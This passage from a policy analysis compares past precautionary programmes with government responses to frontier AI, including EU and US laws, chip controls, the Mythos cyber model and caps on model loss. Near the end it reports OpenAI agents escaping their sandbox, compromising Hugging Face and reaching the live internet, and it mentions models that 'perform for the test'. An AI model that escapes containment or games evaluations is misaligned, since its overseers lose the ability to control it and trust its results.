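Democracies led all five programmes, which shows that they can act early but is much weaker evidence that they did so because they were democracies. The five cases are not independent, because the United States led or helped to lead them all, and it was also the richest large country and had the most scientists. A fair comparison would need an autocracy with similar resources. In the 1970s the only one that came close was the Soviet Union, which used genetic engineering to make weapons. China has similar resources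 now, and its planned asteroid test suggests that it can take part in such programmes. A list of programmes led by democracies also leaves out early action by autocracies, such as the one-child policy.

Wealth and technical ability are therefore at least as good as regime type at explaining why certain countries led. Administrative capacity better explains Covid deaths. Income is a less convincing explanation, because Vietnam did well in 2020 while Britain and the United States had high death rates.

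Regime type more clearly affects whether outsiders can find out what a government is doing. People in democracies broke rules too, but an article in *Science* and a Senate hearing made the San Francisco laboratory's breach public within a year. The Soviet weapons programme had been running for nearly twenty years when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large it was.

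## What governments have done so far about advanced AI

Democracies led all five of the earlier programmes, but China was the first major power to adopt binding national rules for the models behind chatbots, in 2023. The European Union and several American states have since passed their own laws. In April 2026, officials in the United States, Britain and Japan called their banks to meetings because a new model could find software flaws that people had missed for decades.

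### The harms governments foresee

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their particular concerns included cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation and the difficulty of controlling such models.

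California's law has a more exact definition. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

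The US federal government worries mainly about cyberattacks. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", but by then his administration had spent five months preparing banks for AI-assisted hacking.

### Laws for developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, tell companies that build on it what they need to know, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Regulators presume such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion calculations a second would get there in about a month:

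10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the law's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, but left the main duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

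Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest frontier developers. California and New York define these as developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
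| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a large developer. One with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the EU law, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

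California makes developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and these will let someone other than the developer check its work. Britain used independent assessors in a similar way before 2000.

Federal politicians may override some of these laws. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. It also notes that the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

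### China's rules and American chip controls

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and make sure the model refuses at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

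These rules give Chinese officials a power over model releases that no American regulator has, but the officials use it mainly to control political content. A model that is good at finding software flaws can still pass their review. China addresses catastrophic risks mostly in non-binding guidance, such as an official 2025 framework that lists loss of control among the dangers.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. From 19 November 2026 it also requires licences for such chips in data centres elsewhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Breaking export law can mean up to 20 years in prison. The controls seem to matter, as The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to this computing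 power.

The chip rules are one-sided as a safety measure because they slow Chinese developers but not American ones. China also cannot get the chips by promising to use them safely, whereas a country could escape the ozone treaty's trade limits by joining the treaty.

### Institutes that test models

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Japan has an institute too. None of the three can stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly in testing.

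Governments also share a summary of the science. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report resembles the expert assessments that supported the ozone treaty, but no treaty body has to consider its findings and change the rules. The experts describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and the report makes no policy recommendations to resolve it.

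### The alarm over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through an effort it called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 40 technology companies and a few others, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

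The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among the guests. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" to make sure the bankers knew about them. There is no sign that they ordered the banks to do anything.

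Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had briefed officials before the announcement, but it presented the restricted release as its own decision. Either way, the government had no legal power to require a delay.

Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that Bessent was worried partly because banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives three days after the Washington meeting.

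### Britain and Japan

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and that regulators had to understand the consequences quickly. The Bank convenes a group of financial firms and authorities, which met on 22 April to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the group declared the industry prepared.

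The authorities sounded less confident three weeks later. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in a joint statement that frontier models were already better than a skilled practitioner at cyber operations, as well as faster and cheaper. They told firms to repair flaws faster, check their suppliers and be ready to recover from an attack, and warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. But they added in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". It relied on existing rules. As Bailey (2026) pointed out in July in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, these require banks to show through stress tests and simulated break-ins that they can cope.

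Japan's response is the best documented. On 24 April its Financial Services Agency brought together the governor of the Bank of Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office, the heads of the three largest banks and the chief of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, called the danger "a threat that is already upon us". The participants agreed to set up a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing. When a reporter asked whether Japan would restrict such models, she replied that nobody had decided and that restrictions might not be possible, since a later model could be open to everyone (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

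The working group first met on 14 May. It had 36 members, according to Reuters' Okasaka. The Financial Services Agency's list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as banks, insurers' associations and the companies that maintain banking software. Eight days later, the agency asked financial institutions to take nine measures, within about a month as a guideline. Its *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) resembles a Year 2000 plan. The agency asked banks to rank their systems by importance, close unnecessary access points, make sure that contractors could work at night and on holidays, and prepare to shut down a service themselves if the danger grew.

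Banks normally test a repair before installing it, because a bad one can bring a system down. The Japanese agency told them to consider testing less so that they could install repairs sooner, and warned executives that this might cause more outages. It thus accepted a small, certain drawback to reduce a larger, uncertain danger. The agency also acknowledged that nobody had established that frontier models could break into well-defended systems, although Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

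Some security specialists thought governments were overreacting. ThaiCERT's *Japan’s Financial Sector on Alert Over Mythos, Fears Advanced Vulnerability Discovery Capabilities* (2026) summarizes their argument that most attackers use leaked passwords or trick employees, and rarely need an unknown flaw. This is a reason not to spend everything on the threat from one model, but it doesn't weaken the case for most of Japan's requests, which were for ordinary security work to be done faster.

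### The American order

When the European Central Bank told banks in May to speed up their technology fixes, US regulators had still not set any formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order that month but postponed it because of concerns about regulation.

Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary, with no penalty for refusing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump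 Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* stresses that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order also created Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, checks them and decides which to repair first. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports. But companies may be reluctant to contribute. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that shares its flaws could face regulators or lawsuits. American companies had the same fear before 2000, and Congress had to pass a law to ease it.

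The government's own access to Mythos was uneven. The Federal Reserve helped warn banks about Mythos but had no access to it for at least three months afterwards, according to a CNBC article reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

Secrecy makes the American system hard to judge. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for testing models and would share it only with selected companies. Officials have good reason to hide unrepaired flaws, but they could publish the level of ability at which a model gets special treatment, as space agencies published their thresholds for asteroid warnings. Unless they do, outsiders can't tell whether the government has changed its threshold.

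In late September, AI executives at the White House signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

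### The attacks that autumn

AI-assisted attacks rose sharply a few months after the warnings. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. These figures include attacks that did not use AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

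The officials who raised the alarm in April were therefore right that attacks would increase, but less accurate about how. The British centre found that attackers were mostly using cheap open models or illegally resold access, that their methods were not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. These findings fit the sceptics' view of what matters most, and also mean that Britain and Japan asked for the right measures.

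The effect of the measures is harder to judge. Large banks in the three countries have not reported a disaster, but they were among the best-defended targets to begin with, and nobody has compared banks that followed the advice with banks that did not. The banks evidently still see a danger, since by October the largest American ones were also planning what to do after a successful attack or other AI catastrophe, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026).

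### How early, and which tasks

The table grades each measure by the worst harm it is meant to prevent.

| Measure | Degree of early action | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Before any harm | Judging warnings, setting limits |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Before any harm | Judging warnings |
| US chip rules | Before any harm | Setting limits |
| Chinese registration and labelling | After early signs | Setting limits |
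| AI security institutes | Before any harm | Searching for dangerous abilities |
| International AI Safety Report | Before any harm | Judging warnings |
| Requests to banks after Mythos | After early signs | Repairing |
| US order and Gold Eagle | After early signs | Searching for flaws, repairing |
| US task force | After early signs | Coordination, with no stated powers |
| Manchester Compact | Before any harm, if adopted | Judging warnings, setting limits |

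The response to Mythos gets the middle grade because criminals were already using weaker models, though officials acted before anyone was known to have used a model as capable as Mythos to attack a bank. Several measures in the top grade are early but weak. A duty to publish a safety plan, for example, commits a state to much less than the ban on CFC sprays did.

Governments have done the most to judge warnings and the least to build reserves. No government has announced a public reserve for an AI emergency, such as spare systems that could keep payments and hospitals running after an attack. Japanese bankers warned that a severe breach could force them back to cash, but planning for that is left to each bank. No government searches for undeclared training of dangerous models, which would be comparable to the air measurements that exposed the illegal CFC-11. Developers have voluntarily paused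 some work and proposed common limits on capability, but none of these laws limits how capable a model may be.

### Whether international rules need a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The international record so far partly supports this view. No treaty restricts the most dangerous models. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights and democracy and lets members exempt national security.

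Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that countries have governed before. These are poor counterexamples, because people had already seen Hiroshima and many epidemics when governments acted. The Montreal Protocol is a better one, because governments signed it before they had settled what caused the ozone hole, though the hole itself had alarmed the public.

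The EU's law is stronger evidence, since 27 countries accepted binding duties and large fines without an AI disaster. The response to Mythos also suggests that a convincing demonstration can partly substitute for a crisis in prompting governments to act. Japan issued detailed instructions to its whole financial sector within 45 days of the model's announcement, and Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial authorities (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)). By July Bailey was calling for international testing of frontier models before wider deployment. But governments produced only advice and requests this quickly. In late May British regulators still said they did not want to regulate AI in finance, because the technology was changing so fast (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK banks, sector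 supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*).

Actual harm has not clearly been more effective in prompting regulation. On 19 November, as attacks were increasing, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A much worse attack might change his mind, or it might lead only to more money for cyber defence, just as many disasters have led to more money for existing institutions.

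On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so countries that broke the compact would face no penalty unless members later wrote it into a treaty or their own laws. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles in place before Britain introduces a dedicated AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

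## Which methods carry over to advanced AI

AI researchers have been borrowing from the earlier programmes for almost ten years. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited researchers and executives to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI principles, 23 voluntary statements about research, ethics and long-term issues. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

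Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the organisers copied what critics of the original meeting liked least, which was that the people building a technology met by invitation and defined its risks for everyone else. The AI meeting also lacked the parts of the original that had worked. The 1974 pause came before the original meeting, which was a way to end it, and NIH could later refuse grants to anyone who ignored the rules. The AI researchers wrote their principles six years before the institute asked for a pause, and no funder could enforce either.

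Biologists had already found the format hard to reuse. Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000 at which many of the original organisers, joined by ethicists, lawyers and officials, agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had grown. In 2015 Berg helped organise a similar meeting on editing the genes of human embryos, but it did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from doing so three years later.

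### Copied features and recurring ones

When several programmes develop the same method independently, it suggests that different people met the same problem and found the same answer. This is better evidence that the method works than copying, which is weak evidence because people copy what they admire. Most of the similarities between the five programmes seem to have arisen independently. For example, Neustadt and Fineberg recommended triggers after the swine flu affair, and space agencies adopted them forty years later, with no known link between the two. The clearest attempt to pass methods on was GAO's proposal in 2000 to use the Y2K methods for computer security.

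| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Year 2000 | Asteroids | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official with authority | NIH director, over grant holders | None; members decide jointly | Koskinen in the US, mostly by persuasion | Head of a very small NASA office | Strong in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Independent technical assessment | Weak at Asilomar, stronger in Britain | Expert panels | GAO and British assessors | Three centres calculate separately | Seldom before Covid |
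| Adjustable limits | Yes, mostly loosened | Yes, mostly tightened | No | No | During outbreaks only |
| Dated duties with public reporting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but NASA missed the date | Rarely |
| Payments to reluctant parties | Grants, on condition of compliance | Multilateral Fund | Free courses for small firms | No | Vaccines for virus samples, not yet agreed |
| Rehearsals | No | No | Clocks set forward | Exercises and the DART test | Yes, often without follow-up |
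| Triggers | No | Only for the treaty's start | The date itself | Published thresholds | Alert levels, with few fixed actions |

No programme had all seven features. Independent assessment was the most common, and it was weakest in the programmes with the most disappointing results. But Britain and the United States had plans, officials and rehearsals for pandemics and still did badly, so having a feature on paper doesn't guarantee success. The table can't show whether the ozone treaty succeeded because of its features or because the problem was easy.

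### Montreal and Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, is the best available test of whether the methods of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, work for other problems. Like the Montreal Protocol, it set dated cuts for industrialised countries, asked less of developing ones and made members report their emissions. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto because he thought it would seriously harm the economy.

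Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, lists seven similarities between ozone depletion and climate change. In both, for instance, the gases come from many countries and stay in the air for a very long time, and rich countries caused most of the damage. He explains the agreements' different results mainly by what American officials expected the United States to gain. They believed it would profit from the ozone cuts even if it made them alone, but influential studies suggested it would lose from Kyoto even if every other member complied.

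Britain's record supports the view that circumstances matter more than design. Britain was slow to accept limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American positions (Orszag and Dinan, 2008, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*). A general liking for environmental treaties can't explain either country's behaviour.

The comparison can't isolate a single cause, because the treaties' designs also differed. Kyoto didn't require developing countries to cut emissions, while the ozone treaty gave them extra time to make cuts. Kyoto also didn't limit trade with countries outside the treaty. Sunstein notes that the economist Scott Barrett reached similar conclusions in 1999 but put more weight on enforcement and on "leakage", which happens when a polluting activity moves to a country without limits. The ozone treaty's trade limits discouraged leakage.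 Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that a much wider range of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion, and that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change.

Costs also depend partly on policy. Companies found cheaper replacements for CFCs once they knew limits were coming, so an official who assumed that costs would stay at their 1980 level would have rejected a treaty that turned out to be well worth its cost.

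Restraint on frontier AI could resemble either treaty, depending on how much danger a government thinks restraint would remove. Suppose restraint costs a country $100 billion, an AI catastrophe would cost it $10 trillion, and a country acting alone achieves a third of the risk reduction that all countries could achieve together.

| Reduction in risk if all countries act | Benefit to the country if it acts alone | Benefit if all act | Sensible choice |
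|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $17 billion | $50 billion | Refuse |
| 2 percentage points | $67 billion | $200 billion | Act only if others are bound to |
| 5 percentage points | $167 billion | $500 billion | Act even alone |

A government that expects AI limits to reduce the risk by 0.5 points would see them as American officials saw the Kyoto Protocol, while one that expects a reduction of 5 points would see them as those officials saw the ozone treaty. Experts who disagree about the danger of AI therefore also disagree about which treaty AI limits resemble. Payments could persuade the more doubtful government, but it would want at least $50 billion to cover its loss. The ozone treaty's fund started with $240 million for three years, including the share for China and India.

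The Foreign Service Journal (2010) concluded instead from the two treaties that American governments usually fail when they try to make domestic policy through international negotiations. The United States had banned CFC sprays at home before it asked other countries to do so, but it had no comparable climate law when it negotiated Kyoto. Britain's current plan to seek international principles on AI before passing its own AI law is closer to the American approach to Kyoto.

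### How the hazards compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Year 2000 | Asteroids | Pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | No | No | Yes | Yes, once found | No | No |
| Identifiable cause | Suspected microbes | CFCs, after years of dispute | Two-digit years | The asteroid | A virus nobody can name in advance | Several, some disputed |
| Number of producers | Few laboratories | Few chemical companies | Millions of system owners | None | None, unless someone makes the virus | A handful at the frontier, more close behind |
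| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Yes, for nearly every use | Four-digit years | Not needed | Not needed | Weaker or narrower models, for some uses |
| Ease of detection | Low | High, from the air | Moderate, by testing | High for large objects | Moderate | Moderate for data centres, low for software |
| Military rivalry | Yes, in secret | No | Little | Possible over deflection | Some | Strong |
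| Speed of change | Years | Decades | None | None | Weeks | Months |
| Value of what governments restrict | Unknown at first, later large | Modest | Nothing restricted | Nothing restricted | Travel and trade, in emergencies | Very high |

AI is most like the ozone problem in its small number of leading producers. A rule on training the most capable models would apply to a few companies, as limits on making CFCs did. A rule covering every use of AI would face the difficulty Magraw sees in climate change, because many people would have to change many activities. Governments can therefore partly determine which of these problems they face when they decide what to restrict.

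Governments can't choose how much a technology is worth to the companies that sell it. CFCs were a tiny part of DuPont's business, while frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI also develops much faster than governments negotiate treaties. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first CFC warning, about three times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

The closest precedent for military rivalry is recombinant DNA, and it is discouraging. American and British biologists accepted rules on the technology while the Soviet Union used it to build weapons, and nobody outside the country could tell. An AI agreement that relied on trust would be open to the same kind of cheating, and the gain from cheating might be larger.

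### What an analogy can prove

Critics of historical comparisons mostly argue that AI is too different from earlier technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects their objections in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, and that software is easier to hide than uranium. They also argue that private companies lead AI development, and that experts don't agree on the danger of AI as people agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

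Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the cases are not very similar. It can provide concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It can make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing, because serious people once discussed similar ones. It can also provide warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one work Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would probably object to an AI agreement that locked in the present ranking of countries for the same reason.

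The warnings are the most convincing of these uses. A proposal that people once took seriously may still have been a bad one, so history can make bad ideas respectable too. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because she left out works that made no explicit recommendations for AI and works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case closely. Many sceptical works would fall into one of those groups.

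Other critics worry about the evidence, because nobody can rerun the 1940s without the Baruch Plan and the surviving records may be biased. Studying five programmes instead of one helps only a little, because the five are neither independent nor typical. It is safer to identify why a method worked and then check whether the same cause is present in AI.

### Repairs, reserves and coordination

Repair carries over to advanced AI. The Year 2000 campaign worked because owners could find a known kind of fault and had a reason to fix it before it hurt them, and both are true of software flaws that AI can exploit. But the Year 2000 work had an end, whereas each more capable model may find flaws that the last one missed, so programmers will have to keep going. That makes repair more expensive but no less necessary, and defenders can use the same models to look for the flaws first. Repair doesn't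 help with a model that its own developer can't control.

Officials can build reserves without predicting what will go wrong. Spare payment systems, offline records and hospital staff who can work without computers would help after a criminal attack, a faulty repair or an accident with an AI agent. These reserves would be worth having for such ordinary failures, even though they would be little use against a permanent loss of control, the harm that worries some experts most. Manual procedures also don't expire as stockpiled masks do, provided staff keep rehearsing them.

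Coordination is harder to carry over. Koskinen achieved a great deal with little legal power, but everyone he dealt with accepted the Y2K deadline. An AI coordinator would have no such deadline and could end up like the White House pandemic office, which a later president left almost empty even though Congress had protected it by law. Requirements with fixed dates can supply some of the missing pressure. Illinois's annual audits, for example, will produce a report every year whether or not AI is in the news.

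Independent assessment is the feature AI policy most needs and the hardest to arrange, because the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. Those running the ozone treaty's assessments faced a similar problem and recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs, who had no stake in defending the chemicals. Banks, hospitals and software firms could likewise tell governments which AI abilities they need and which they could easily do without. They couldn't tell whether a model is dangerous, so governments would still need their own testers. Even good testers may be misled. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) warns that oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

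### Limits backed by trade and payments

The chip supply gives governments leverage similar to what trade gave the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. One proposal that Hatz reviews, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny essential inputs to countries that don't join. Its name refers to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", but the Montreal Protocol also combined limits, help for members and trade barriers against outsiders.

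The argument for a treaty based on chips is that few companies make the most advanced ones, so members could withhold them. Baker, in another work in the review, argues that inspectors who concentrated on chips could verify an AI treaty about as well as some nuclear treaties. The main argument against a chip-based treaty is that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can copy and run the model without training a new one. The treaty would therefore slow countries that train their own models more than those that steal or download them.

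It is just as important that outsiders can escape trade limits by joining the agreement, as they could under the ozone treaty. American chip controls offer China no such option, so they give it no reason to accept safety rules and a strong reason to build its own chips. As China does so, the controls will provide less leverage. Governments that want to use chips to bring others into an agreement have limited time to offer one.

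### OpenAI's pauses and the 1974 moratorium

OpenAI has gone further than any government in stopping work on frontier AI. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused part of its development in August 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

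A broader pause followed the next month. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tried to break the system again. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October.

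| | Moratorium of 1974 | OpenAI's pause of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Laboratories throughout the field | One company |
| Reason | A feared accident | A safeguard that had already failed |
| Length | Seven months | Eleven days |
| Condition for resuming | New safety rules, agreed at a meeting | Repair and further testing |
| Who decided | About 150 scientists, then NIH | The company |

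The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop valuable work at short notice. They also show why safeguards need testing. In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The September incident exposed a gap in those controls.

But eleven days was only long enough to repair a fault. The biologists used their seven months to write rules for everyone, and a laboratory that obeyed did not fall far behind because its competitors had stopped too. OpenAI stopped alone and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A lead over competitors may not give a developer much time either. In a work that Hatz reviews, Ord points to Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project and argues that rival AI developers would stay close behind even if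 the leader had wartime security.

For a common pause, the leading companies would have to agree on when to stop and what would let them start again. In the United States, they may also fear antitrust law, as companies did before sharing information about the Year 2000 problem. Congress could ease that fear as it did in 1998. The 2023 letter asked for a common pause, but few of its signers ran the laboratories that would have had to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues had asked others to defer experiments they could do themselves.

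### Capping how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a measure that could be used to set common limits. In late November Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

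If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a limit would forbid a developer from going below a certain loss before meeting the safety conditions.

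The measure has advantages over the EU's threshold, which counts the calculations used in training. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of calculations, and loss reflects those gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, calling perplexity a natural measure for limits.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published his company's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and this can greatly improve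 it without changing the loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Similarly, after governments banned CFC sprays, producers promoted other uses of CFCs until emissions rose again. Governments responded by controlling more uses and more chemicals.

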